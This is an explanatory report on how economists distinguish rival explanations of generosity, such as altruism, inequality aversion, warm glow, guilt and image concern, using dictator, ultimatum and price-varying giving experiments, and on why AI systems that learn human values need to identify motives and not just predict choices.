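# Telling apart rival explanations of human generosity, and what this means for AI systems that learn human values

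## Why one generous act has many explanations

In the dictator game, an experiment that economists have repeated dozens of times, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Suppose Anna, the dictator, receives $10 and gives away $5. Her choice is not unusual. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) ran the game with 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University and found that 30% offered exactly half, 33% offered nothing, and no one offered more than half.

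Economists say that people have a social preference when another person's payoff matters to them and not only their own. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this research, Fehr and Charness (2023) conclude that a large majority of people have some social preference and a minority are purely self-interested. It is much harder to tell which social preference a person has, because several quite different motives lead to the same gift. Some AI researchers have the same difficulty because they want to build systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Such a system has to assume something about why a person gave.

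### Seven reasons to give $5

Any of the following would be enough.

- Anna cares about the stranger. She stops at $5 because each further dollar does the stranger a little less good and costs her a little more.
- She dislikes inequality. $10 against nothing bothers her and $5 each does not. Economists call this inequality aversion, and it works in both directions: she would also dislike having less than the stranger.
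- She enjoys giving. The usual name for satisfaction from the act itself, whatever it achieves for the recipient, is warm glow.
- She follows a social norm, here the rule that people split a windfall evenly.
- She does not want to disappoint the stranger. She believes that the stranger expects $5 (a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what someone else believes) and would feel guilty about giving less. This is guilt aversion.
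- She wants to appear generous, to other people or to herself. This is image concern.
- She has misunderstood the game. If she thinks that the stranger can refuse the split, $5 is a prudent offer from someone who would rather keep everything.

A person can also act from several motives at once. Anna may be mildly fond of strangers and mildly worried about looking stingy, and perhaps neither motive alone would have led her to give $5.

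The size of a gift reveals little about the motive behind it. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, point out that when the sum is fixed, giving to the other person and reducing the gap are the same thing. Each dollar Anna hands over makes the stranger a dollar richer and narrows the gap by two, until they have equal shares. The two motives favor different choices only past that point, since a sixth dollar would still help the stranger but would open a gap in the stranger's favor. None of the 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon gave more than half.

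### The standard experiments

The dictator game belongs to a small group of experiments in which one choice clearly earns the player the most money. Researchers treat systematic departures from that choice as a sign of social preferences.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible.

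In the trust game, two players start with the same amount of money. One can send some of it to the other, and the experimenter increases whatever is sent. The receiver then decides how much to send back, and earns most by sending back nothing. The gift exchange game has a similar structure but is set in a workplace. An employer offers a fixed wage, and the worker then chooses how much effort to make. Effort lowers the worker's earnings but raises the total that the two can share. Because the wage does not depend on effort, the worker earns most by making the least effort, yet workers respond to higher wages by working harder.

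In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The public goods game extends this to a group. Each player chooses how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. If there are four players and the experimenter doubles the pot, each token contributed returns half a token to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses half a token. Many people contribute anyway, though when a group plays repeatedly, contributions often fall very low by the last round.

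Researchers usually have people play these games once, with a partner whose identity they never learn. Outside the laboratory, generous people can benefit because neighbours return favours and tell others about them. A single anonymous round excludes both benefits. Fehr and Charness call this a conservative strategy but note that it may also remove parts of social life that shape the preferences being studied.

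Anonymity is not the same as privacy, though. In the usual dictator game, the recipient knows the rules, and so knows what some unnamed person did with $10. Dana and colleagues borrow an example from the social theorist Jon Elster: most people would not pick their noses in front of a passing train, even though they will never see the passengers again. People may therefore give to protect their image or avoid disappointing someone, even when the experiment rules out reputation as a motive.

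Dictators give away around 20% of the money on average, and ultimatum proposers offer about twice that. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2025) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40%, with responders rejecting 16% of offers. Proposers offered a smaller share when there was more money to divide, but Fehr and Charness cite experiments in which many of these behaviours still appeared at stakes of up to $10,000.

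The 40% reflects an unknown mix of kindness and prudence, because even a selfish proposer will make a decent offer if they expect responders to reject low ones. Rejections are easier to interpret, since the responder gives up money and has no later round in which to profit from having been tough. But they also have rival explanations: the responder may dislike ending up with less than the proposer, or may want to punish an unkind offer. Economists call the wish to reward kind intentions and punish unkind ones reciprocity, which may also explain why people send money back in the trust game.

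Selfish-looking acts are ambiguous as well. Fehr and Charness describe an ultimatum game with two responders who compete for an offer of 3% of the money. Suppose both would reject anything under 40% if alone with the proposer. Each may still accept the 3% if they expect the other to accept, because refusing would then not prevent the unequal result. An observer who saw only the acceptance would mistake a strong dislike of inequality for greed. In the same review, Fehr and Charness value these games as proof that social preferences exist, but call them "a poor tool for the precise identification" of what those preferences are like.

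### Observational equivalence and identification

"Identification" is a term from econometrics, the branch of statistics that economists use. According to *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the concept, the economist Philip Wright seems to have been the first to recognise the identification problem, in 1915. Figures for pig iron appeared to show a demand curve that sloped upwards, as if buyers wanted more iron the more it cost. Wright saw that this was really the supply curve, because shifts in demand had traced out how much producers would sell at each price.

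Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same choices in the data at hand. A motive, or its strength, is identified when only one of the rival explanations could have produced that kind of data. Lewbel asks what one could learn from an unlimited amount of the type of data one has, and this matters most for Anna's case. If researchers always give the dictator $10 and tell the recipient everything, a million more dictators will leave altruism, inequality aversion and guilt aversion as hard to separate as 40 did. Researchers need a different situation, in which the explanations predict different choices.

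Ambiguous data can still rule out some explanations while leaving several possible, which econometricians call set identification. Anna's $5 rules out a dictator who understood the rules and cared only about her own money. We can therefore conclude that Anna cared about something else only if we assume she understood the rules. Lewbel notes that identification always requires a model, even in purely experimental settings.

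### Why a value learner needs more than good predictions

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour and then acts on the result. Researchers like the idea because nobody can write down everything that people care about. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), an early statement of the approach, also describes how it can go wrong, using an old parable about a program trained to spot tanks in photographs of woods. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, and the program had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. In the dictator game, the stranger's income and the equality of the split go together as the tanks and the clouds did.

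Motives matter for a system that learns human values because its actions can put people in situations that were not in its data. If it only had to forecast the next dictator game, it could ignore motives and predict roughly the same behavior it had seen before.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the resulting difficulty the value generalization problem: people care about far more than they ever have occasion to show. (The paper's example is not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom, a preference that most people have never had to act on.) To predict such values a system has to know why a person values the things she visibly pursues. If Miriam gets a flu shot, a crude learner may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and miss that she wants to avoid the flu.

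Giving has the same structure. Someone who cares about the stranger gives as a means of helping, while someone after a warm glow treats giving as the end. De Font-Reaulx is optimistic that a system could work out such connections, because people's values are rationally related and some can be inferred from others. That seems right for scorpions, but it helps less with Anna, since giving in order to help and giving for the pleasure of it are both rational.

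A system can also predict a person's actions accurately while being badly wrong about her motives. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time.

Now suppose that an AI assistant has watched Anna give $5 again and again, and that she lets it handle some of her money. It could make her gifts secretly. It could take account of what other people have already given. It could set up an automatic transfer, so that she never has to decide. Whether she would want any of this depends on why she was giving. For each motive on its own, the predictions are roughly these:

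| Why Anna gave $5 | What she gives if the stranger will never know of the gift or the game | What she gives if someone else has already given the stranger $5 | Whether an automatic transfer of her $5 is as good to her as giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the stranger | $5 | Less than $5 | Yes |
| Dislike of inequality | $5 | $2.50, which leaves both with $7.50 | Yes |
| Warm glow | $5 | $5 | No, there is no act to enjoy |
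| Social norm | $5, if she keeps to the rule unobserved | $5 if the rule is to share half, $2.50 if it is to end up equal | Probably |
| Fear of disappointing | Nothing, since the stranger expects nothing | Less, if she thinks the stranger now expects less of her | Yes, if the stranger expected $5 |
| Wanting to look generous to others | Nothing, if nobody else can see it either | About $5, since the other gift earns her no credit | No, it earns her no credit |
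| Misunderstanding | Nothing, once she understands the rules | Nothing, once she understands the rules | No, she would rather keep the money |

Experimenters have tested versions of these situations and found that people do behave differently in them. Dana and colleagues let dictators choose a split, then unexpectedly offered them $9 to leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear of the game. Eleven of the 40 accepted. Money alone doesn't explain this, because they could have kept $10, or kept $9 and given the recipient $1. In a later version, the recipient would never learn of the game either way, and only one dictator paid to leave. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) points out that such people prefer to give when they have to play, but would rather keep the money if they can avoid playing. If an assistant saw only their gifts and looked for more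 strangers to help on their behalf, it would put them back in the situation they had paid a dollar to avoid.

Some people also value gifts they didn't choose to make. Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, gave each of 19 women $100 and compared voluntary transfers to a food bank with mandatory, tax-like ones. Someone who cares only about the food bank's income should be equally satisfied with either kind, and someone who gives only for the warm glow should get no satisfaction from the mandatory kind. The women reported about 10% more satisfaction with the voluntary transfers. Some of that difference could come from being free to refuse a bad deal, but a difference remained after the researchers accounted for the money the women saved by refusing.

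None of the three changes does much to separate concern for the stranger from dislike of inequality. Both motives can lead people to give in secret, both weaken when someone else has already given, and both can be satisfied by an automatic transfer. Warm glow is just as hard to distinguish from a wish to think well of oneself, because both require a choice but no audience. Distinguishing the motives in each pair requires other experimental designs, and finding those requires stating exactly what each theory predicts.

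## The rival models and where their predictions coincide

Economists write each motive as a utility function, a formula that gives every option a number, and assume that people pick the option with the highest number. Below, x is the chooser's own payoff, y is the other person's payoff and U is the chooser's utility. A purely selfish person has U = x, and the rival theories add different terms to this formula.

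### One weight when behind, one when ahead

A distributional preference is a social preference that depends only on who ends up with what. For two people, Fehr and Charness write most such preferences as one pair of formulas:

U = (1 − α)x + αy, if x is less than y

U = (1 − β)x + βy, if x is at least y

Here α (alpha) is the weight the chooser puts on the other person's payoff when the chooser is behind, and β (beta) is the weight when the chooser is ahead or level. If β is 0.2, a chooser who is ahead or level counts a dollar for the other person as 0.2 and a dollar for themselves as 0.8. Both α and β lie between −1 and 1. Both are zero for a selfish person, negative for a spiteful person, and positive for an altruist. An inequality-averse person has a negative α and a positive β, and so wants to lower the other's payoff when behind and raise it when ahead.

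The best-known model of inequality aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They wanted one explanation for two sets of results that seemed to conflict: people turn down unfair offers in bargaining, yet put up with very unequal outcomes in competitive markets. Their formula for two players is

U = x − a·max(y − x, 0) − b·max(x − y, 0)

The first "max" is how many dollars the chooser is behind, and the second is how many dollars the chooser is ahead. Each dollar behind lowers the chooser's utility by a, and each dollar ahead lowers it by b. (In larger groups, the chooser compares payoffs with every other player and averages the gaps.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a, because evidence from psychology suggests that people mind being behind more than being ahead. They keep b below 1, since at b = 1 a person would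 be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead. They see no reason to cap a. Someone with a = 4 who is behind would give up $1 to make the other person lose $1.25.

Fehr and Schmidt write α for the parameter called a here. Their formula for someone who is behind multiplies out to (1 + a)x − ay, so their α is the α used here with the sign reversed. Their β is the same as the β used here. A published estimate of "α = 0.8" in their notation describes a person who strongly resents being behind, but under this report's convention it would describe a very generous one.

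Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, start from a similar idea, that people care about their own money and their relative standing. In their model, U = f(x, s), where x is the chooser's own money and s is the chooser's share of all the money paid out. The chooser prefers more money for a given share, and an equal share for a given amount of money. With two players, the chooser again puts a negative weight on the other player's money when behind and a positive weight on it when ahead, though the function is curved, so a pair of fixed weights only approximates it.

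With three players, the two models make different predictions. Suppose you have $5, and the other two have either $5 each or $0 and $10. In Ockenfels and Bolton's model, you are indifferent between the two cases because your share is a third in both. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, you are worse off by 2.5a + 2.5b when the other two have unequal amounts.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, doubted that people want to reduce differences at all. They noticed that in the games which had inspired these models, a player could usually hurt someone only in a way that also reduced inequality, and only after that person had given them a reason to retaliate. The games therefore could not show whether inequality was what bothered people. In their alternative, people care about the total and especially about whoever has least:

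U = (1 − λ)x + λ[δ·min(x, y) + (1 − δ)(x + y)]

λ (lambda) measures how much the chooser cares about social welfare as opposed to their own payoff. δ (delta) measures how much of that concern goes to the worse-off person, with the rest going to the total. To put the formula in the two-weight form, collect the terms in x and y and rescale them so that they add up to one:

α = λ(1 − δ) / [1 + λ(1 − δ)]

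β = λ / [1 + λ(1 − δ)]

A person with λ = 0.75 and δ = 2/3, for example, has α = 0.2 and β = 0.6. Neither weight can be negative, so such a person never pays to make anyone poorer. This version therefore cannot explain why people reject ultimatum offers. To explain these rejections, Charness and Rabin add a crude form of reciprocity, in which both weights drop by a fixed amount when the other player has misbehaved.

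The economists James Andreoni and John Miller used a curved function instead, with what economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

U = [(1 − w)x^ρ + w·y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on the other person's payoff and ρ (rho), which is at most 1, controls how willing the chooser is to trade one person's dollars against the other's. When ρ = 1, the chooser adds up the weighted payoffs, so α and β both equal w. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller payoff counts. Andreoni and Miller chose this form to summarise how dictators behaved when the cost of giving varied. Some of them gave even when giving increased inequality. As in Charness and Rabin's basic version, the other person's payoff never counts negatively.

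The curve is needed because fixed weights predict that a dictator dividing $10 will give nothing, half or everything. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which about 60% of dictators gave something between nothing and half, and they accept that this refutes the linear version of their own model. They also fix the problem with a curve, which makes each further dollar of advantage more unpleasant than the last.

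### What dividing a fixed sum cannot reveal

Two hypothetical people, Ben and Clara, each have $10 to divide with a stranger. Ben is inequality averse, with α = −0.3 and β = 0.6. Clara is an altruist, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6.

When Ben and Clara are ahead, they have the same weight, 0.6, so they value each split in the same way. Keeping $6 and giving $4 is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 to either of them. An equal split is worth 5, so both give at least $5. If they gave a sixth dollar, they would be behind, and α would apply instead. Keeping $4 and giving $6 is worth 1.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.4 to Ben and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 to Clara. Clara minds this less than Ben does, but both prefer the equal split, so both give $5.

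Anyone with β above 0.5 and α below 0.5 gives $5. The gift therefore puts a lower limit on β but leaves α almost entirely open. We can't tell from the gift whether α is positive or negative, and that sign distinguishes an altruist from someone who is inequality averse.

Each of them now chooses between two pairs of payoffs, (4, 4) and (4, 7), where the first number is their own payoff. Both value the equal pair at 4.

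| | Value of (4, 4) | Value of (4, 7) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (α = −0.3) | 4 | 1.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 7 = 3.1 | (4, 4) |
| Clara (α = 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6 | (4, 7) |

Ben denies a stranger $3 that would have cost him nothing. Clara lets the stranger have it. (Strictly, Ben falls outside Fehr and Schmidt's limits, because he minds being ahead more than being behind. With α = −0.7 he would be inside them and would make the same choices.)

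Curved utility functions would not tell the models apart when the sum is fixed at $10. If the giver keeps x, the other player's payoff, y, is always 10 − x and the gap between them is always 2x − 10. Any concern for the other's payoff can therefore be rewritten as a concern about the gap that ranks every possible split in the same order. To separate the two concerns, an experimenter has to offer pairs of payoffs with different totals or change what it costs to give.

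The same problem arises within Andreoni and Miller's model. A dictator with w = 0.3 and ρ close to 0 gives $3 out of $10, and so does one with w = 0.396 and ρ = 0.5. If the experimenter doubles every dollar given, the first still gives $3 and the second gives about $4.60.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

Real people do not choose as consistently as Ben and Clara. They misread a screen, lose interest or change their minds, and a single odd choice would refute a model that allowed no errors. Researchers therefore add a behavioural model, an assumption that links preferences to choices and includes the mistakes. The usual one is the logit rule. For two options A and B,

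P(A) = e^(γU(A)) / [e^(γU(A)) + e^(γU(B))]

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and γ (gamma) is the precision of the choice. When γ is 0, the person chooses each option half the time. When γ is very large, the person almost always chooses the better option. In between, the person chooses the worse option less often when it is much worse than when it is only slightly worse.

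Suppose γ = 1. Ben's options differ by 0.9, so he takes (4, 4) about 71% of the time. Clara's differ by 0.6, so she takes (4, 7) about 65% of the time. An observer who sees one choice from each could easily mix them up. With γ = 5, the figures rise to 99% and 95%.

The rule also makes it possible to confuse differences in α with differences in γ. The difference in value between (4, 7) and (4, 4) is 3α, so the probabilities depend only on γ times α. Someone with α = −0.3 and γ = 1 behaves in this choice just like someone with α = −0.1 and γ = 3. Repeating the question can't distinguish a strong dislike that a person acts on erratically from a mild one that a person acts on reliably, but asking questions that also change the chooser's own payoff can.

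Charness and Rabin used this rule to fit one set of weights to all their participants together. They warned that this approach treats real differences between people as noise, and so is a crude way to estimate how many people of each kind there are.

### Kindness, guilt and reputation

Ben would reject an ultimatum offer of $1 out of $10, because accepting is worth 1.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −1.4 to him and rejecting is worth 0. Someone motivated by reciprocity might reject the same offer without minding inequality at all. The economist Matthew Rabin modelled that motive in 1993:

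U = x + r × (how kind I believe you are being to me) × (how kind I am being to you)

The number r is the strength of the motive. Kindness is positive when a player deliberately gives the other more than a fair payoff, and negative when the player gives less. Because the two kindness terms are multiplied, returning kindness for kindness raises utility, and so does returning unkindness for unkindness. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can end up cooperating because each sees the other's cooperation as kind, or defecting because each sees the other's defection as unkind.

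If the other player had no choice to make, there is no kindness or unkindness to respond to, and the extra term is zero. The recipient in a dictator game has no choice to make, so reciprocity alone would never lead Anna, the dictator who gave $5, to give anything.

Rabin's model covers only games in which two players move at the same time. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, the model allows the second to cooperate even after the first has defected, which people almost never do. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the theory to games with any number of players who move in turn. They kept the product of the two kindness terms, but each player now reassesses the others' kindness as the game proceeds. The second player can therefore match the first player's choice, as many people do in experiments.

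Guilt aversion also depends on beliefs, but on different ones. In the simplest version of the theory, which Dufwenberg developed with Pierpaolo Battigalli,

U = x − θ·max(τ − y, 0)

Here τ (tau) is the amount the chooser believes the other person expects to receive, and θ (theta) is the chooser's sensitivity to guilt. If θ is above 1 and Anna believes the stranger expects $5, she gives exactly $5, because the guilt from each dollar short would outweigh the benefit of keeping that dollar.

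Dufwenberg's original example was a marriage. A wife can support her husband through a profitable education, after which he can stay and share the proceeds, 2 each, or leave with all 4. He has promised to stay. Here τ is his estimate of the probability she gave to his staying, and leaving is worth 4 − θτ to him. With θ = 3, he stays if he thinks she was more than two-thirds sure that he would. The theory cannot explain rejected ultimatum offers, because guilt never gives anyone a reason to make another person poorer.

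Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled image concern. Fehr and Charness give a simplified version:

U = v·g − c(g) + μ·E(v given g)

The size of the gift is g, its cost to the giver is c(g), and v is how much the giver really values giving. The last term is reputation. E(v given g) is what observers infer about v, on average, after seeing the gift, and μ (mu) combines how visible the gift is with how much the giver cares about looking generous. Anna gets a lot of credit for giving $5 if observers think only very generous people give that much. If they think everybody does, she gets very little, but giving less would embarrass her. For self-image, the observer is Anna herself later, when she remembers what she did but not why.

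The full model adds payment to the giver for the good deed. People want to seem generous and not greedy, but payment makes it harder for observers to tell which motive led to the deed.

### Pleasure in giving, norms and Kantian reasoning

Andreoni's theory of warm glow began with a puzzle about taxes. Suppose donors care only about their own consumption, x, and the total that reaches a good cause, G. If the government takes a dollar from a donor and passes it to the cause, the donor can restore the arrangement they had before by giving a dollar less. Public money should therefore displace private gifts dollar for dollar. As Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, recount, empirical studies contradicted that prediction. Andreoni's answer was to let the donor's own gift, g, count separately:

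U = u(x, G, g)

Capraro and colleagues still class this as a preference over outcomes, because x, G and g are all amounts of money. But it is not a distributional preference, because even when everyone ends up with the same amounts in two cases, the donor can prefer the one in which they gave the gift. In the standard dictator game the stranger's income is the gift, so G and g are equal and the data don't show which one Anna cares about.

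Models of norm compliance add a term for how acceptable an action is. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber's version is

U = v(x) + φ·N(action)

where v(x) is the value of the money to the chooser, N is how socially appropriate people consider the action, and φ (phi) is how much the chooser cares. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider's version instead subtracts a penalty that grows as a contribution falls further below the norm, and is zero for anyone who meets it. The case for such models is that people choose differently between the same amounts of money when the wording or the other available options change. The danger is that N can explain anything if researchers are free to choose it after seeing the data. Krupka and Weber avoided this by measuring it separately: they asked people to rate each action and paid them for matching the most common rating.

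N describes what other people would approve of. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* proposes replacing it with what the chooser personally thinks is right, and separates both from the descriptive norm, which is what other people actually do. In Capraro and colleagues' example, a vegan choosing between a $5 steak and a $10 vegan meal may know that most people would find the steak appropriate, and still pay twice as much to avoid it.

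Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull took their idea from Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only in ways that everybody could adopt. In a game with the same options for both players,

U = (1 − k)·π(s, t) + k·π(s, s)

Here π(s, t) is the chooser's payoff from doing s while the other player does t, and π(s, s) is what the payoff would be if both did s. The number k, from 0 to 1, is the degree of morality. Alger and Weibull expect such people to exist because evolutionary selection favours a k above zero if people tend to meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance.

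Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the partner gets 0. If a person with k = 0.4 expects her partner to cooperate, she values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8. If she expects her partner to defect, she values cooperating at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and defecting at 1. She therefore cooperates in both cases. Ben also cooperates if he expects his partner to, because getting 4 while his partner gets 0 is worth only 1.6 to him, but he defects if he expects defection. Their choices would therefore be the same with partners they expect to cooperate.

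### The same gift from nearly every model

Almost all these models can produce Anna's $5. Fewer can explain why a responder rejects a low ultimatum offer.

| Model | When Anna gives exactly $5 of $10 | Can it explain a rejected ultimatum offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | β is above 0.5 | Yes, if α is negative |
| Ockenfels and Bolton | She gives in whole dollars and strongly dislikes having more than half | Yes |
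| Charness and Rabin | β is above 0.5 and α below 0.5 | Only with the term for misbehaviour |
| Andreoni and Miller | w is 0.5, with ρ below 1 | No |
| Reciprocity | Never, since the stranger has done nothing kind | Yes |
| Guilt aversion | θ is above 1 and she thinks the stranger expects $5 | No |
| Warm glow | She enjoys giving the fifth dollar more than keeping it, but not the sixth | The model does not cover this game |
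| Image concern | $5 gives her the best balance of reputation and cost | The model does not cover this game |
| Norm compliance | The norm is an equal split and φ is large enough | Yes, if the norm is to refuse unfair offers |
| Alger and Weibull | k is 1, and extra dollars matter less to people who have more | No |

(Alger and Weibull's model applies to the dictator game only if people choose before they know which role they will have.)

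It is more useful to compare the models by the information they require than by whether they fit both games, because a person can give for one reason and reject an offer for another. A payoff-based model requires only the amounts that people end up with, while a belief-based model also requires information about what people think about each other's intentions, expectations or opinions.

No choice of weights or curves lets a payoff-based model reproduce all the predictions of a belief-based one. Suppose a proposer offers a responder $2 and keeps $8. In one version of the game the proposer could have offered an equal split, and in the other this was the only split available. The responder's options are the same in both versions, either $2 for themselves and $8 for the proposer or nothing for either, so any function of x and y must predict the same response. A reciprocity model can predict different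 responses, because the proposer was unkind only if they turned down the equal split. Similarly, in a guilt model Anna's choice changes with what she thinks the stranger expects, even though her possible splits of the $10 stay the same.

Belief-based models are harder to use, however. What I believe about your intentions depends on what I think you expect of me, so researchers have to work out beliefs and actions together, and there is often more than one solution. Fehr and Charness point out an odd solution in Rabin's model. The proposer could split $10 equally but offers $2, knowing that the responder will refuse, and the responder does refuse, each acting out of hostility to the other. It is hard to see why a proposer would make an offer knowing it will be refused.

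Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter but left them out of their formula to keep it simple. They argue that the parameters a and b can stand in for intentions, because people who punish bad intentions behave as if they disliked being behind, and people who reward good intentions behave as if they disliked being ahead. This works as long as unfair outcomes come from unfair people, but it fails when a random device makes the offer, because the responder is just as far behind and has nobody to blame.

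## Changing the price of giving: altruism, inequality aversion and efficiency

Ben, who dislikes inequality, and Clara, who is an altruist, both give $5 out of $10. Their different motives lead to the same gift when it costs them a dollar to give someone else a dollar. Experimenters can change that price by tripling each dollar given, or by letting people pay to stop a stranger from getting ahead, and then see at what price each person changes their choice.

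### Reading a weight from a price

Suppose the chooser is ahead and can give up $1 so that the other person receives k dollars. Losing the dollar lowers her utility by 1 − β, and the other person's gain raises it by kβ, so she gives if β is above 1/(1 + k). At the ordinary price, where k is 1, she gives only if β is above 1/2. If the experimenter triples each gift, a β above 1/4 is enough. Someone who gives when k is 3 but refuses when k is 2 must have a β between 1/4 and 1/3, and testing more prices narrows the range further.

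The experimenter then repeats the exercise with the chooser behind, where the same condition applies to α. Inequality-averse people refuse to give at every price here because their α is negative, so the experimenter can't tell from their refusals how negative it is. To find out, the experimenter also has to let them pay to take money away from the other person. Paying $1 to remove k dollars from someone who is ahead is worthwhile only if α is below −1/(k − 1), which is −1/4 when k is 5.

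One way to offer that trade is to let both payoffs rise together, as in a choice between (4, 4) and (5, 9), with the chooser's payoff first. Selfish people and altruists both take (5, 9). Anyone who prefers (4, 4) gives up $1 to deny the other person $5, and so has an α below −1/4.

### Consistent givers with different tastes

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, recruited 176 volunteers from economics courses and gave each of them a series of budgets of 40 to 100 tokens. For each budget, the volunteer decided how many tokens to keep and how many to pass to an anonymous partner. A token could be worth more points to one of them than to the other, and this set the price of giving. Points were worth 10 cents each, and the researchers paid out one budget chosen at random.

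| Points the giver loses for each point the partner gains | Tokens | Average share passed | Weight needed for passing to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 9% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 40 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 60 | 21% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 60 | 24% | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 32% | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 40 | 32% | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 40 | 37% | 0.20 |

(The two most extreme prices come from a single session of 34 people. The last column assumes fixed weights, so it refers to β until the payoffs are level and to α after that.)

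The GARP of the title is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a test of whether a person's choices are consistent. Imagine someone with 60 tokens to divide between themselves and a partner. When each token is worth 2 points if kept and 1 if passed, they pass 50, which leaves them with 20 points and their partner with 50. When each token is worth 1 point if kept and 2 if passed, they pass only 10, which leaves them with 50 points and their partner with 20. In each case they could have chosen the outcome they picked in the other, with points to spare. No utility function that increases with extra points can explain both choices.

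Only 18 of the 176 volunteers made inconsistent choices, and only three of them were inconsistent by more than a small margin. The test was fairly demanding, because about 78% of people choosing at random would have failed it with eight budgets, and 95% with the eleven used in the last session. So people's generosity responds to prices in an orderly way, much as their shopping does. But we can infer little about their motives from this consistency, because a person who keeps everything passes the test, and so does a person who always splits equally.

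The volunteers were consistent in different ways. Forty kept everything on every budget, 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 maximised the total by giving the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. Andreoni and Miller matched everyone else to the nearest of these patterns, which put 47% of all volunteers in the selfish group, 30% in the equalising group and 22% in the group that maximised the total.

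The choices of the 25 equalisers are still ambiguous, because a person with a β of 0.9 equalises on every budget in the table whether their α is −0.3 or 0.1. To distinguish these cases, Andreoni and Miller gave the 34 people in the last session another task, in which both payoffs rose together. In one version, the chooser held 10 tokens, the partner held 130, and the chooser set the value of every token between 0 and 10 cents. With fixed weights, each extra cent per token is worth 10 + 120α to the chooser, so anyone with an α below −1/12 should set the value at zero.

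Most people chose the full 10 cents. Eight of the 34 reduced the value when they were behind, but only one ever reduced it to zero. The seven who reduced it on the 10-and-130 budget chose 5 cents on average, which suggests that they disliked both the gap and losing money, and wanted a compromise that fixed weights don't allow. Half of the people who reduced values also made choices elsewhere that were inconsistent with any standard utility function.

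### Helping someone who is already ahead

If most people don't mind a stranger having more, they may even pay to make it happen. Charness and Rabin tested this with 467 participants, most of them students, in Barcelona and Berkeley. In several of their 29 games, one person chose between two pairs of payoffs. In Berkeley, 100 units were worth $1. The table gives the chooser's payoff first, and the last column shows what choosing the second pair implies under fixed weights.

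| Choice (own, other) | Chose the second pair | Implies |
|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (400, 750) | 69% of 26 | α of at least 0 |
| (400, 400) or (375, 750) | 50% of 32 | α of at least 1/15 |
| (700, 200) or (600, 600) | 73% of 22 | β of at least 1/5 |
| (600, 300) or (500, 700) | 33% of 36 | 3β + 2α of at least 1 |
| (800, 0) or (400, 400) | 22% of 32 | β of at least 1/2 |
| (200, 800) or (0, 0) | None of 36 | α of −1/3 or lower |

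The 69% is weaker evidence than it seems for generosity towards people who are better off, because a selfish person gets 400 either way and might choose at random. The result does limit how common inequality aversion can be in this group, because only 31% kept the payoffs equal, even though doing so didn't reduce their own payoff.

In the second choice, someone who picks the unequal pair gives up 25 units to make a stranger 350 units richer, which leaves the stranger well ahead of them. The equal pair is worth 400 to the chooser whatever their weights are. The unequal pair is worth (1 − α) × 375 + α × 750, or 375 + 375α. Someone who prefers the unequal pair therefore has 375α of at least 25, so their α is at least 1/15. Half of the Berkeley group chose the unequal pair, as did 48% of 48 people in Barcelona.

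An α of 1/15 is small, and the price was very low. Charness and Rabin also report two choices from an experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf, in which 108 people could give up 25 pesetas either to help or to hurt someone else. In the choice between (625, 625) and (600, 1200), 67% took the unequal pair, which requires an α of at least 1/24. In the choice between (625, 1200) and (600, 600), only 12% paid to lower the other person's payoff, which requires an α of −1/23 or lower. Perhaps a fifth of people therefore cared too little about the other's payoff to spend 25 pesetas on changing it in either direction.

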